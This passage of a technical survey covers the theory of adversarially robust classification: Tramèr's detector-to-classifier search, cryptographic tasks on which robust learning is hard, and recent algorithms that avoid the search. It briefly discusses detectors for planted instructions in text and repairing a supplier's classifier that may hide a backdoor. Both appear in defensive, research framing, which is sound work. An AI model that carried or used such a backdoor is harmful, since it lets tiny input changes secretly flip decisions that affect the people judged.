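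The extra computing doesn't weaken the test, because it went into training, and the classifier in Theorem 4 gets no more training than the detector it comes from. Most of the surveyed detectors add a simple statistical check to an ordinary network, while the classifiers in Tramèr's comparison had gone through compute-intensive adversarial training, probably with a million generated images. If such training improves robustness, a detector trained with less computing should be less likely to match those classifiers, and a claim that it far exceeds them is even more surprising. A developer who trains a detector on generated images should compare it with classifiers trained in the same way.

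The test would be in doubt if extra computing at prediction time could make a fixed image classifier much more robust. None of the image experiments comes close to showing this under an adaptive attack. The clearest gain, OpenAI's seven points, was against alterations designed to fool other models.

The size of the gap also matters. If slow classifiers could beat fast ones by ten points, Yu and colleagues' two-point lead would no longer look suspicious. But the search would have to add 45 points to explain Miller and colleagues' claim.

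The argument is weaker outside image classification. Suppose a developer claims to have built a detector for instructions planted in text, and the claim implies that a slow language model could resist them far better than any fast one. The claim may well be true, because longer reasoning already produces large gains on this kind of task. A fair comparison would be between the implied model and models that reason for as long as possible. But even those do far less computing than an exhaustive search, and nobody can run that search to measure how much more robustness it would add.

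## Are there tasks where only a slow classifier can be robust?

Theorists have proved that on some artificial tasks, a slow classifier can label nearly every attacked input correctly, while every fast one does about as well as guessing. Nobody has shown that slow image classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones.

### Slow classifiers and slow learning

Of the four explanations that Bubeck and colleagues list for adversarial examples, they argue for the one that blames computing: a robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient, but finding it takes too long. The list leaves out the possibility that the finished classifier itself has to be slow. A follow-up paper by the same group and Yin Tat Lee added it. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, therefore sort tasks into five kinds:

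1. No robust classifier exists.
2. Robust classifiers exist, but all of them are slow.
3. A fast robust classifier exists, but finding it takes too much data.
4. A fast robust classifier exists and the data are sufficient, but finding it takes too much computing.
5. A learner can find a fast robust classifier quickly, although people may not have discovered the right method yet.

"Fast" here means that the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Computation is the obstacle in both kinds 2 and 4. In kind 2, every robust classifier is slow to run, so unlimited time to prepare doesn't help. In kind 4, a fast robust classifier exists but is hard to find, and anyone who was given it could use it immediately.

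### A task that defeats statistical queries

Proving that no fast algorithm can solve a problem is very difficult, so theorists often prove it for a restricted kind of algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues use the statistical query model, in which the learner submits a function that scores every input between 0 and 1 and receives the average score of each class to within τ, but never sees individual examples. A learner with real data could answer T such queries from roughly T/τ² examples. Most standard learning methods fit the model, including the gradient descent that trains neural networks, because they only use averages over the data.

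In the task, two classes differ only along a few hidden directions of a d-dimensional space, and both follow the same bell curve in all other directions. Along each hidden direction the classes take different values, chosen so that simple averages are the same for both. In the smallest version, class A takes the values −1 and 1 equally often. Class B takes 0 two thirds of the time, and √3 and −√3 one sixth of the time each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and an average cube of 0, exactly like the standard bell curve, yet a value from A is always at least 0.73 away from a value from B. With 100 hidden directions, any two inputs from different classes are at least 7.3 apart in ℓ2 distance.

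Anyone who knows the hidden directions can therefore classify inputs quickly and robustly, but a learner who doesn't has to find them among exponentially many candidates that are nearly perpendicular to one another. A query is informative only if its scoring function is aligned with the hidden directions, and any single query is aligned with only a tiny share of the candidates. Bubeck and colleagues prove that a learner needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise. Robust empirical risk minimisation needs only a number of examples proportional to d, but it would have to check every candidate.

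So far the task is hard even without an attacker. Adding one more value to every input makes ordinary learning easy. The value is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other, so a linear classifier can read the label from it. An attacker who can change inputs by more than ρ can erase this signal, which leaves the learner with the original problem.

The proof covers only statistical query algorithms. That excludes nearest-neighbour classifiers, for example, although Bubeck and colleagues expect them to fail too. The proof also uses slightly blurred hidden values. The blurring matters because in 2022 Ilias Diakonikolas and Daniel Kane found a fast algorithm, outside the statistical query model, for similar tasks in which the hidden values are exact or nearly exact.

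### When every robust classifier is slow

Degwekar and colleagues avoid this restriction with a task on which no fast classifier can be robust, whatever method produced it. The task is built from a function g that answers 0 or 1 for each string of n bits, and that no fast program can predict noticeably better than by guessing. Such functions exist. There are 2^(2^n) possible functions and far fewer short programs, so choosing the answers at random will almost always produce one.

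1. Pick a random string x.
2. For class 0, write g(x) after x. For class 1, write the opposite of g(x) after x.
3. Encode the result with an error-correcting code that can repair changes to an eighth of its bits.
4. Put the label in front as one extra bit.

A classifier that reads the first bit is always right unless an attacker sets that bit to 0, in which case it has to get the label from the remaining bits. Decoding them is fast and recovers x and the bit after it, but the classifier can't tell whether that bit is g(x) or its opposite without computing g(x). A slow classifier can look up g(x) in a table, which has about 10^30 entries for n = 100. It is right even if the attacker also changes an eighth of the code's bits. No fast classifier does noticeably better than guessing, even if its designers had unlimited time to prepare it.

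This proof needs no unproved assumption, but making the examples is slow too, because it also requires g. Degwekar and colleagues fix this with a function f that is easy to compute but hard to reverse. The examples contain f(x) and a bit that is easy to calculate from x. Whoever makes an example starts with x, whereas the classifier sees only f(x) and would have to work backwards.

### Can a fast detector always become a fast classifier?

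Neither version settles whether the search in Theorem 4 is ever unavoidable, because the theorem starts from a detector, which may be fast. Tramèr says the main open problem is whether his reduction can be made efficient, which he considers implausible. Another task from Degwekar and colleagues supports his view.

Two classes can be built from n random strings of 8n bits each. Class 0 contains the bitwise sum of every subset of these strings, with 1 + 1 = 0. Class 1 contains the same sums with every bit flipped. A fast detector can use linear algebra to label exact members of each class and reject every other input. For large n, every member of class 0 almost certainly differs from every member of class 1 in more than 20% of the bits, so the detector is robust to changes in up to 20% of the bits.

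A slow classifier is robust to changes in 10% of the bits (Theorem 4). A fast classifier with the same robustness would have to identify a string's class after an attacker had flipped a random 10% of its bits. Degwekar and colleagues assume that no fast program can do this, even one whose designers had unlimited time to study the strings. The assumption is a version of a long-standing conjecture about decoding random codes. If it holds, no general method can turn every fast, robust detector into a fast classifier that is robust at half the radius. The same is true for a tenth of the radius, because the assumption covers any fixed percentage of flipped bits.

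### When a fast robust classifier exists but is hard to find

If we replace the task's hard function g with a pseudorandom function, the robust classifier becomes fast to run but hard to find. A pseudorandom function is easy to compute with a secret key but looks random to any fast program without the key. With the key, the classifier only has to decode the input and compute the function. A learner who sees only examples can't predict the function on new strings, so it can't find any classifier that does better than guessing under attack.

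A learner can't produce new examples in this task either, because that also requires the key. Degwekar and colleagues therefore give a second construction, in which the learner can discover everything about the clean data and still fail. The secret is a sparse matrix E, and all arithmetic is again on bits, with 1 + 1 = 0.

1. Draw a random matrix A with n rows and 8n columns, and a random matrix S with n rows and n columns.
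2. Draw the secret matrix E, with n rows and 8n columns. Each row has exactly t ones in random places, where t is an odd number slightly below √n/3.
3. Form a matrix H by stacking A on top of SA + E.
4. For class 0, draw a random string y of 8n bits with Hy = 0. For class 1, draw such a string and flip every bit.

A learner can use linear algebra on a modest number of clean examples to work out which strings belong to each class. It can then label clean inputs perfectly and generate any number of new ones.

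The robust classifier multiplies the input by E and counts the ones in the result, which has n entries. For a clean input from class 0, Ey = 0, because every row of E is a sum of rows of H. For class 1, all n entries are 1, because flipping every bit of y changes each entry t times, and t is odd. If an attacker flips one bit of the input, the result changes only where the matching column of E has a one, and with near certainty no column has more than t ones. An attacker who flips up to √n bits can therefore change at most √n × t entries, which is less than n/3. Class 0 always gives fewer than n/3 ones and class 1 more than 2n/3, so the classifier can draw the line at n/2. (The paper prints the cut-off as n, which must be a slip, since the count can never exceed n.)

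For example, when n = 3,600, an input has 28,800 bits and t is 19. An attacker who flips 60 bits changes at most 1,140 of the 3,600 entries. A computer could still find E by guessing at this size, so the task becomes hard only for much larger n.

To show that a learner can't find a robust classifier, Degwekar and colleagues use an attack that flips t random bits. They rely on learning parity with noise, a standard assumption in cryptography. Under this assumption, if someone adds up randomly chosen rows of a random matrix and flips a few bits of the sum, no fast program can distinguish the result from random bits. Each row of SA + E is such a noisy sum of rows of A, so H looks like a completely random matrix. If H were completely random, an attacked input from class 0 would also be a noisy sum and would look like random bits. An attacked input from class 1 would look the same, because random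 bits are still random after they are all flipped, so no fast learner can do noticeably better than guessing.

The sparse matrix also improves on the follow-up paper by Bubeck's group. In that paper, the two classes are pseudorandom strings and truly random strings, and a secret key tells them apart. But the key works only on unaltered strings, so the robust classifier has to try every way of undoing the attacker's changes, the same kind of search as in Theorem 4. For a string of 1,000 bits, there are about 166 million ways to undo three flips, which a computer can check, but about 10^57 ways to undo 30. E tolerates a growing number of flips without any search.

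Generated data, which made CIFAR-10 classifiers more robust, cannot help on this task, because the learner can already generate perfect examples without limit.

### From hard tasks to cryptography

These tasks are hard because they are built on cryptography, and Degwekar and colleagues prove that, conversely, a task with a large enough gap between slow and fast classifiers implies that basic cryptographic tools exist. Suppose a fast program can generate the task's examples, and some robust classifier is right on at least 90% of each class under attack. Suppose also that a single fast attack holds every classifier that a fast learner can find to at most 60%. Then one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography depends on them.

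The proof applies the attack to examples from both classes. The robust classifier can tell the two sets of attacked examples apart, so the sets are very different, but no fast program can distinguish them well. An older theorem turns any such pair of sets into a one-way function. The exact percentages are not important.

Some hard tasks would provide a form of public-key encryption. To send a 0 or a 1, the sender takes an example from that class and applies the attack. Only someone with the robust classifier can read the message. In the sparse-matrix task, E is the private key, and the security proof is the same as for Michael Alekhnovich's 2003 encryption scheme.

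Degwekar and colleagues call this a win-win result, because people get either a fast way to learn robust classifiers or new cryptography. They would be very surprised if recognising photographs produced encryption schemes. They therefore suggest that natural tasks with a robust classifier also have a fast algorithm for learning one, which people haven't discovered yet.

The theorem gives only weak support for this optimism, because it applies only when one attack defeats every learner. Attackers of image classifiers usually design each attack for a particular network, and networks can often learn to resist a fixed attack by training on it. Learning to classify photographs robustly may therefore be hard even if the theorem doesn't apply. Degwekar and colleagues acknowledge that they can't derive one-way functions from attacks that adapt to the classifier.

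Gluch et al. (2025), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove a related result: every learning task has at least one of a watermark, a defence against adversarial inputs, or a transferable attack. A transferable attack is a fast algorithm that produces inputs that look like ordinary data but fool every fast defender. Gluch et al. use encryption to construct a task with such an attack. They also show that tasks with bounded VC dimension always allow a defence.

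### Classifiers that are safe only from limited attackers

In all the tasks so far, limits on computing hurt the defender. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) ask in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* whether the same limits could hurt the attacker instead. Most encryption already works this way, since an intruder could break it with unlimited time, which no real intruder has.

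The construction uses digital signatures. A private key produces a signature for a message, and a matching public key lets anyone check it. Without the private key, no fast program can produce a valid signature for a new message, though a slow program could find one by trying every possible signature.

The construction starts with any task that has an ordinary classifier that small changes can fool. For each input x, whoever creates the example generates a new key pair and signs x. They attach the signature, along with the public key encoded in an error-correcting code. The new classifier decodes the key and checks the signature. It rejects the input if the signature is invalid and otherwise returns the ordinary classifier's label for x.

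An attacker who changes x needs a new signature, which a fast program can't forge. The attacker also can't substitute their own key, because the key is encoded so that replacing it takes too many changes. Garg and colleagues prove that a fast attacker's success rate is at most slightly higher than the ordinary classifier's error rate on clean inputs. An unlimited attacker can change x as before and find a signature for the new version by exhaustive search. Suppose ten flipped bits are enough to fool the ordinary classifier, signatures have 300 bits, and the encoded key survives 1,000 flips. The new classifier is safe from fast attackers at a radius of 1,000, but an unlimited attacker needs at most 310 flips.

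In a second construction, the classifier always returns a label. Inputs in one class carry many copies of a valid signature, inputs in the other carry copies of an invalid one, and the classifier checks for at least one valid copy. Fast attackers almost never succeed, because they can't forge a valid signature or spoil every copy of one. An attacker with unlimited computation can forge one copy in any input from the invalid class, which changes the label of half of all inputs. But this gap comes from a poor choice of classifier, since one that required most copies to be valid would withstand the unlimited attacker too.

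Garg and colleagues get a stronger result by adding signatures to a task on which no fast learner can find a robust classifier. Unlimited attackers can then defeat any classifier a fast learner produces, even though a classifier safe from fast attackers exists. Conversely, they prove that if a fast program can generate a task's examples, and unlimited attackers do noticeably better than fast ones, then a fast program can generate logic puzzles that almost always have a solution but that no fast program can solve.

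### What an exhaustive search does with such a detector

The classifier with signatures can reject inputs, so it is a detector. If we apply Tramèr's construction to it with ε = 1,000, the radius at which it is safe from fast attackers, the resulting classifier searches up to 500 flips away from any input that the detector rejects.

Suppose an attacker flips one bit of a signature. The detector rejects the input, which starts the search. The original input is one flip away and has the correct label. But the search also covers every version of x with ten flipped bits and a valid signature, all at most 310 flips away in total. The detector accepts all of these and mislabels some. The search may find a mislabeled one first and return its label. The attacker doesn't have to forge a signature for this to happen, because the search finds a valid one.

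This doesn't contradict Theorem 4, which requires the detector to be right even at points that no attacker could find. By that measure, the detector is no more robust at a radius of 1,000 than the ordinary classifier is at ten flips. Safety from every feasible attack is a weaker property, and it isn't enough for an exhaustive search.

If the attack and the search are both fast, then running one after the other is itself a fast attack with a range of ε, so it can end at a wrongly accepted input only about as often as other fast attacks do. The bound of β + γ for heuristic searches also has a version for fast attackers. In this version, β counts only the detector's failures that these attackers can reach, and γ counts every example on which they can make the search find nothing. A fast search therefore has a better guarantee against wrong labels than a slow one. But γ may be large, because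 a fast search is unlikely to find the original after an attacker has flipped 500 random bits.

This leaves a gap in Tramèr's plausibility test, which treats a surprisingly strong detection claim as either a breakthrough in classification or a mistake. The claim could also be true because the detector is safe from every feasible attack, which doesn't imply that a robust classifier exists. Most developers measure robustness by running attacks, so they can't tell from their results whether a detector is safe only in this sense or robust at every point.

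The loophole probably doesn't apply to the detectors he surveyed. Nothing about their simple statistical tests makes wrongly accepted inputs as hard to find as a forged signature, and attackers found such inputs for most of the detectors. A developer who relies on the loophole should explain why these inputs are hard to find.

*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) also compares detecting attacks with correcting them, using definitions in which attackers and defenders have limited resources. Under these definitions, the two are equivalent for classification, but not for tasks with many acceptable outputs, such as generating text.

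### Are these tasks too artificial to matter?

Tramèr mentions these hardness results only briefly, because they concern what he calls "unnatural" distributions. He presumes that human vision is robust to small changes in natural images such as CIFAR-10's, so he concludes that some efficient natural process must achieve this robustness.

The evidence for his claim about human vision is weak, but if he is right, a classifier for photographs can be both robust and fast.

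Human vision is much stronger evidence that a fast robust classifier exists than that a learner can find one. Someone who has the secret matrix E could label attacked strings quickly and almost always correctly. Watching them do so would prove that a fast robust classifier exists, but it would not help anyone else find E.

Results on real photographs are better evidence that photographs differ from these tasks. In the cryptographic constructions, attacks reduce every fast learner to guessing. On CIFAR-10, guessing would give 10% accuracy, while the best model in Bunzel's comparison keeps 75.28% under attack. Photographs are clearly not hard in the same all-or-nothing way, but part of the remaining gap could come from limits on computation, since a task can mix easy examples with hard ones.

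Each hard-to-learn task contains a clue that reveals the label but is easy to erase, and a sturdier pattern that is harder to learn. Image classifiers also seem to rely on fragile clues, but nobody has shown that the sturdier patterns in photographs are nearly as hard to find as a cryptographic key. Bubeck and colleagues think the most important open question about their thesis is whether natural distributions are also hard to learn robustly. They add that the question is difficult even to state precisely, because researchers don't agree on what a natural distribution of images is.

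Garg and colleagues answer the same objection by pointing out that the number of ways to alter an input grows exponentially with its size. They think this leaves room for a large gap between fast and unlimited attackers on more natural tasks too. But a large number of possible alterations doesn't guarantee such a gap, as linear classifiers show.

Still, if the assumption about random codes holds, even artificial examples are enough to refute the claim that Tramèr's search has a fast replacement on every task. Any proof that the search can be avoided must therefore use some property of the task or the classifiers, as *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) does for flat decision boundaries.

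## When can the search be avoided with a proof?

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, prove that if the inputs follow a bell curve, every robust classifier that takes far too long to run has a stand-in that is nearly as accurate, still robust, and easy to compute. How much computation the stand-in takes depends on how much of the data lies close to the original classifier's decision boundary. The hard tasks built from cryptography don't contradict this result, because their inputs are specially encoded strings and don't follow a bell curve.

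### Measuring how much data lies near the boundary

All distances here are ℓ2, so the boundary volume of a classifier f, the share of inputs within r of a point with a different label, is

Bdry_r(f) = Pr[ some z with ‖z‖ ≤ r has f(x + z) ≠ f(x) ]

Unlike robust risk, boundary volume does not depend on the true label. A classifier that always gives the same answer has a boundary volume of zero, however often it is wrong. A learner must therefore also keep the error rate low. Robust risk is at most the sum of the error rate and the boundary volume, because an attacker can get an example mislabelled only if the classifier was already wrong on it or the classifier's answer changes somewhere in the ball around it.

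A classifier has boundary profile K if its boundary volume is at most K × r at every radius r. Suppose each input consists of d independent values drawn from the standard bell curve. A halfspace, which is a classifier with a single flat boundary, then has a K of 0.8, because an input lies within r of the boundary only if one bell-curve value falls in an interval of length 2r, and the probability of that is at most about 0.8r. A classifier that combines the answers of m halfspaces can change its label only on their m boundaries, so its K is at most 0.8m. The limit K × r is uninformative when r is larger than 1/K, because it then exceeds 100%.

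### Accurate polynomials can be fragile

Classifiers with a small K are easy to learn if accuracy is the only goal. The standard method, polynomial regression, finds the polynomial of degree k that comes closest on average to the labels 0 and 1, then outputs 1 wherever the polynomial exceeds a threshold. This takes time of order d^k, because the polynomial can have about that many coefficients.

The degree needed depends on the Gaussian surface area Γ, which is the limit of the boundary volume divided by 2r as r shrinks to zero. *Agnostic learning in (almost) optimal time via Gaussian surface area* (Pesenti, Slot and Wiedmer, 2026) proves that a degree of order Γ²/ε², times a logarithm, is enough to get within ε of the lowest error rate in the class. The previous general bound, from 2008, was Γ²/ε⁴. The proof averages the target classifier over random noise, which changes the classifier little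 if few inputs lie near its boundary. The high-degree terms of the averaged function shrink quickly, so the proof can drop them.

Regression is therefore fast because the target is robust, but the polynomial it returns may not be robust. If the allowed extra error ε is 0.1, the degree is of order 100. One polynomial of degree 100 is the product of the first 100 input values, and its sign flips whenever any of them crosses zero. An attacker with range r = 0.01 can flip the sign on about 55% of inputs, compared with 0.8% for a halfspace. Regression wouldn't choose this polynomial to approximate a halfspace, but its guarantee covers only the error rate. The polynomial it does choose could mislabel many tiny regions that together contain very little of the data but lie close to most of it.

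A learner that always returned a halfspace would avoid the problem. When Lange and Vasilyan worked on this in 2025, the best such learner for bell-curve data had a running time with an exponent of order 1/ε⁴. For the broader family of distributions they studied, no such learner was known to run in less than exponential time.

### Sampling near the input instead of searching

*Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* keeps polynomial regression and repairs its output. The data must be log-concave, meaning that the logarithm of the probability density has no dips. Bell curves and uniform distributions over a cube both qualify. (The proof also requires that extreme values be rare and that the data be scaled equally in all directions.) The method has three steps:

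1. Run polynomial regression with two extra constraints. Random noise must rarely change the label, and very few inputs may be isolated, which means that most of their noisy copies get a different label from their own.
2. Turn the polynomial into a classifier by choosing thresholds. No single threshold is sure to meet all the requirements at once, so the method finds a mixture of four that does. It then cuts the space into four parallel slabs and uses one threshold in each.
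3. When labelling an input, add random noise to it many times. If the great majority of the noisy copies get a different label from the input itself, switch the input's label.

The number of slabs must be small because each cut between slabs adds boundary. A mixture of about 1/ε² thresholds would be easier to find, but its cuts would put too many inputs near a change of label.

The third step, called a local corrector, replaces the search. It closely resembles randomised smoothing, using noise with a standard deviation of 10r in every direction. Suppose fewer than 10% of the noisy copies of x get a different label from x, and an attacker moves x to z, at most r away. The noisy copies of x and z have almost the same distribution, so the share with any given label differs by at most about 4 percentage points. At least 86% of z's copies therefore have x's label. If z has a different label, it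 is isolated, and the corrector switches it to x's label. If z already has x's label, at most 14% of its copies disagree, and the corrector leaves it alone. After correction, every point within r of x has the same label, so there is no need to search through them.

The final classifier's error rate is within order ε of the best halfspace's, and its boundary volume is of order r + ε. Because of the extra ε, the guarantee on boundary volume stops improving once r is much smaller than ε. The running time is d to a power of order 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, as for ordinary regression.

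Each correction would need only about log(1/δ)/ε² noisy copies if we accepted a small chance δ of error each time. But Lange and Vasilyan want a fixed classifier whose guarantee holds for all inputs at once, so they reuse one set of noise samples for every input. That set has to be much larger, of order d^k.

The corrector works for halfspaces because they have no isolated points, since at least half of the noise always moves an input further onto its own side. It can fail even for a classifier with just two flat boundaries. For example, a classifier might output 1 only inside a band of width r/100. Noise with a standard deviation of 10r moves more than 99.9% of an input's noisy copies out of the band, so every point inside it is isolated, and the corrector erases the band. If r is much larger than ε, the band can contain more than an ε share of the data, and erasing it lowers accuracy too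 much.

### Adding a coordinate for distance to the boundary

For more general boundaries, Lange and colleagues control the polynomial over the whole ball during training. Suppose a polynomial P's highest and lowest values in each ball differed by only order Kr on average. If we picked a threshold at random between 0 and 1 and answered 1 wherever P exceeded it, the label could change inside a ball only if the threshold fell between P's lowest and highest values there. The boundary volume would therefore also be of order Kr on average. But computing a polynomial's highest value in a ball is NP-hard in general, so the exhaustive search would return, this time during training.

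Their solution is to learn a polynomial Q(x, a) with one more variable than the input has. The idea comes from an ideal function B(x, a) that equals the target classifier f when a = 0. When a is positive, B expands the region labelled 1 by a distance a in every direction, and when a is negative, B shrinks it by |a|. B(x, r) is therefore 1 if any point within r of x has label 1, and B(x, −r) is 1 only if all of them do, ignoring points exactly on the edge. Suppose f labels every number from 0 upwards as 1. For x = 1 and r = 2, B(x, r) is 1 and B(x, −r) is 0, because the points within r of x run from −1 to 3 and include both labels. For x = 5, both values are 1. The average of B(x, r) − B(x, −r) over x equals the boundary volume.

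The training examples show only which side of the boundary each input is on, so they contain no direct information about B away from a = 0. The learner makes up for this by requiring Q to be consistent with itself:

‖∇ₓQ‖ ≤ ∂Q/∂a

The left side is the fastest rate at which Q can change as the input moves, and the right side is the rate at which Q rises as a increases. If this condition holds everywhere, two values of Q are enough to bound the polynomial over an entire ball.

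To see this, let y be any point within r of x. Travel in a straight line from (x, r) to (y, 0), so that after time t the position is

(x + t(y − x)/r, r − t), for t from 0 to r.

The input moves at a speed of at most 1 while a falls at a speed of exactly 1. By the chain rule, the rate of change of Q along the way is

∇ₓQ · (y − x)/r − ∂Q/∂a ≤ ‖∇ₓQ‖ − ∂Q/∂a ≤ 0.

Integrating from t = 0 to t = r gives Q(y, 0) − Q(x, r) ≤ 0. On the path from (x, −r) to (y, 0), a rises instead, and the same argument shows that Q never decreases. Together,

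Q(x, −r) ≤ Q(y, 0) ≤ Q(x, r) for every y in the ball.

For a linear score w · x + b, we can take Q(x, a) = w · x + b + ‖w‖a. The bounds are then w · x + b ± ‖w‖r, which are exactly the lowest and highest scores in the ball. For a curved polynomial, the bounds may be wider than the true range but never narrower.

The extra variable lets Q be steep near the boundary, as long as Q(x, r) − Q(x, −r) is small on average. An accurate polynomial has to climb from near 0 to near 1 around the boundary. A fixed limit on steepness everywhere would be simpler, but it would make that climb too gradual. The learner minimises the average error of Q(x, 0) subject to self-consistency and the limit on the average difference. Both constraints are convex in the polynomial's coefficients, so standard methods can find the best solution.

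### Relaxing the condition

The full algorithm has to relax self-consistency, because a polynomial that satisfies it exactly everywhere might not be accurate enough. It allows a tiny violation on average. Since an attacker can choose the worst point, a bound on the average isn't enough, so the algorithm also blurs Q with random noise. After blurring, the values at neighbouring points are averages over overlapping regions, so the violation can't be small at one and large at the other. If we widen the bounds by r on each side, they then hold in every ball except those around a small share of inputs, at most Kr/4.

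Like the halfspace learner, the algorithm cuts the space into strips and varies the threshold between them. It uses three thresholds and at most 24 cuts, which it places using the necklace-splitting theorem. The cuts alone can increase the boundary volume by up to about 19r.

Lange and colleagues credit GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, with proposing the extra variable and the new method for placing the cuts. They also used later OpenAI models to develop and check the arguments.

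### How close the running times are to the limit

The resulting classifier has a boundary volume of order Kr, and its error rate is within ε of the best among all classifiers with profile K. The running time is d to the power

K²/ε² + K⁴r²/ε⁴,

up to logarithmic factors. If the attacker's range is at most about ε/K, the first term dominates. At the largest meaningful range, r = 1/K, the exponent is of order K²/ε⁴. The table gives the exponents for several kinds of classifier, leaving out constants and logarithms of K, 1/ε and 1/(Kr).

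| Classifier | K | Exponent for range up to ε/K | Exponent for any range | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | constant | 1/ε² | 1/ε⁴ | 1/ε² |
| Intersection of m halfspaces | √(log m) | log m / ε² | log m / ε⁴ | log m / log log m + 1/ε² |
| Any combination of m halfspaces | m | m²/ε² | m²/ε⁴ | m²/ε² |
| Convex region | d^(1/4) | √d / ε² | √d / ε⁴ | √d / log d + 1/ε² |

The lower bounds apply to learners that use only statistical queries, and they hold even if the learner ignores robustness. For small attack ranges, robustness therefore adds almost nothing to the exponent. For larger ranges, it isn't known whether the gap between ε² and ε⁴ is real.

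These guarantees compare the learner only with other classifiers of profile K. Zhang and colleagues compare learners with the best classifier of any kind. They prove that in some cases a learner that improves as fast as possible on clean inputs cannot also improve as fast as possible under attack.

The assumption about the data is essential. If the data is uniform over an exponentially large set of codewords, all far apart, then any labelling of the codewords is robust. A learner can't predict the labels it hasn't seen, so it needs exponentially many examples. Lange and colleagues extend their theorem from bell curves to a family of similar distributions, but the extension depends on a result that Pierre Bizeul and Boaz Klartag had only announced.

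On suitable data, the algorithm makes Tramèr's search unnecessary, but doesn't speed it up. It learns a robust classifier from examples, without a detector, and competes with every classifier of profile K, including those that are too slow to run. But the classifier from Theorem 4 may not have a useful profile, because the theorem limits robust risk at only one radius, and K has to work at every radius. A classifier with 5% robust risk at radius 0.1 could still have 5% of inputs within 0.0001 of its boundary, so its K would be at least 500.

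### Polynomial time can still be unusable

For fixed K and ε, all these learners run in polynomial time, which theorists count as efficient. But if K = 1 and the classifier's error rate may be up to 10 percentage points above that of the best one available (ε = 0.1), then K²/ε² is 100. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, d = 3,072 and d^100 is about 10^349.

Counting the coefficients directly gives a smaller number, but it is still far too large. A polynomial of degree 100 in 3,073 variables can have about 10^191 coefficients, and the computer would need many of them both to train and to label a single image. Accepting an ε of 0.3 lowers the exponent to about 11, but d^11 is still more than 10^38.

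Logarithms and constants make matters worse. The formula of Pesenti and colleagues for ordinary regression gives a degree of about 15,000 when Γ = 1 and ε = 0.1. For the robust learner with K = 1, ε = 0.1 and r = 0.01, the most favourable constants that the proof allows give a degree of about 75,000. The polynomial could then have more than 10^5,600 coefficients. The ball of radius 4/255 that Tramèr's classifier has to search around a CIFAR-10 image holds about 10^2931 images, so at this size the "efficient" algorithm would be slower than the exhaustive search. (Proofs like these rarely try to minimise constants, so a careful implementation might manage with a much lower degree.)

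A step can be too slow to run even if its running time hardly depends on the size of the input. To place its cuts, the robust learner takes a sample of N examples and tries different ways of dividing it. The analysis gives an upper bound of N^25 steps for this, which is 10^75 for only 1,000 examples. The halfspace theorem has a different limitation. It requires ε to be at least d^(−1/7), where d is the number of values in an input, so ε = 0.1 requires inputs with at least ten million values.

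Learning is slow here mainly because the learner must do about as well as the best classifier in a class, even when none of them fits the data perfectly. Robustness isn't the main reason, since the lower bounds apply to ordinary learning too. If some halfspace labels every training example correctly, linear programming finds one quickly. Real tasks may also be much easier than the worst case, as the success of ordinary networks on photographs suggests.

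Photographs also don't meet the assumptions. A log-concave distribution can't have empty regions between its clusters, but the measured distances between images suggest that gaps separate different classes. Nobody knows K for a good classifier of photographs either. The theorems show that robustness doesn't always require an exhaustive search, but they don't provide a usable classifier for images.

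### Repairing a classifier that someone else trained

*Testable Sanitization via Boundary Geometry* (Zampetakis, Mamali and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished classifier instead of training data. Its example is a bank that buys a program for approving loans. The program performs well, but the company that trained it may have hidden a backdoor that lets a tiny change to an application turn a refusal into an approval. An honestly trained program may have similar weaknesses by accident. In both cases the decision boundary passes too close to too many applicants.

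The bank can't simply measure the boundary, because random tests may never find differently labelled points even when they lie close to most inputs. Testable sanitization avoids this problem by using an algorithm that can run the classifier on any input and draw samples of real data. The algorithm must either reject the classifier as too risky or return a repaired version that is robust and gives nearly the same answers. It must accept every classifier whose boundary is small. It may also accept one with a large boundary if the repaired version is robust, so it never has to decide whether the original was robust.

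The method works for any data distribution, but the repaired classifier is robust only at a much smaller radius. As Lange and colleagues describe the result, if the original has a small boundary volume at radius R, the repaired version is robust at about R/√d, and no method can improve on this by more than logarithmic factors. For an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55, so the standard radius of 0.5 would shrink to about 0.009. If an attacker changed a single number in the image, the guarantee would cover a change of at most two of its 255 steps.

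A factor like √d can come from random noise. Noise of length R is spread over d directions, so it moves the input by only about R/√d in any one of them, while an attacker can put the whole change into one direction. A repair based on noisy copies therefore works only if the attack is small compared with R/√d. On bell-curve data of any dimension, the boundary profile limits how often noise changes the label, so the 2026 learner keeps its full radius.

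Accuracy is also limited. The share of answers that the repair may change depends on the size of the boundary, and this dependence is essentially optimal, according to the abstract of the talk at STOC (2026), a conference on theoretical computer science. If the boundary is also smooth, the repaired classifier can agree with the original as closely as the user likes, but Lange and colleagues add that the radius is then restricted.

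Both learning algorithms can also help someone who doesn't trust a supplier. The bank could draw fresh inputs from a bell curve, have the suspect classifier label them, and train a replacement on them with the 2026 algorithm. The replacement has a boundary volume of order Kr even if the original has a backdoor that nobody has found. It gives nearly the same answers as the original only if the original is close to some classifier with profile K.

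If randomness never makes computing much faster, as most theorists believe, a fast program can check the halfspace learner's finished classifier at a given input and confirm that no point within r of that input has a different label. The program never confirms this wrongly, and it fails to confirm it for only a fraction of inputs, of order r + ε. Tramèr's Theorem 5 turns a classifier into a detector at twice the radius by searching the ball around each input. A detector that accepts only confirmed inputs achieves the same result without that search.
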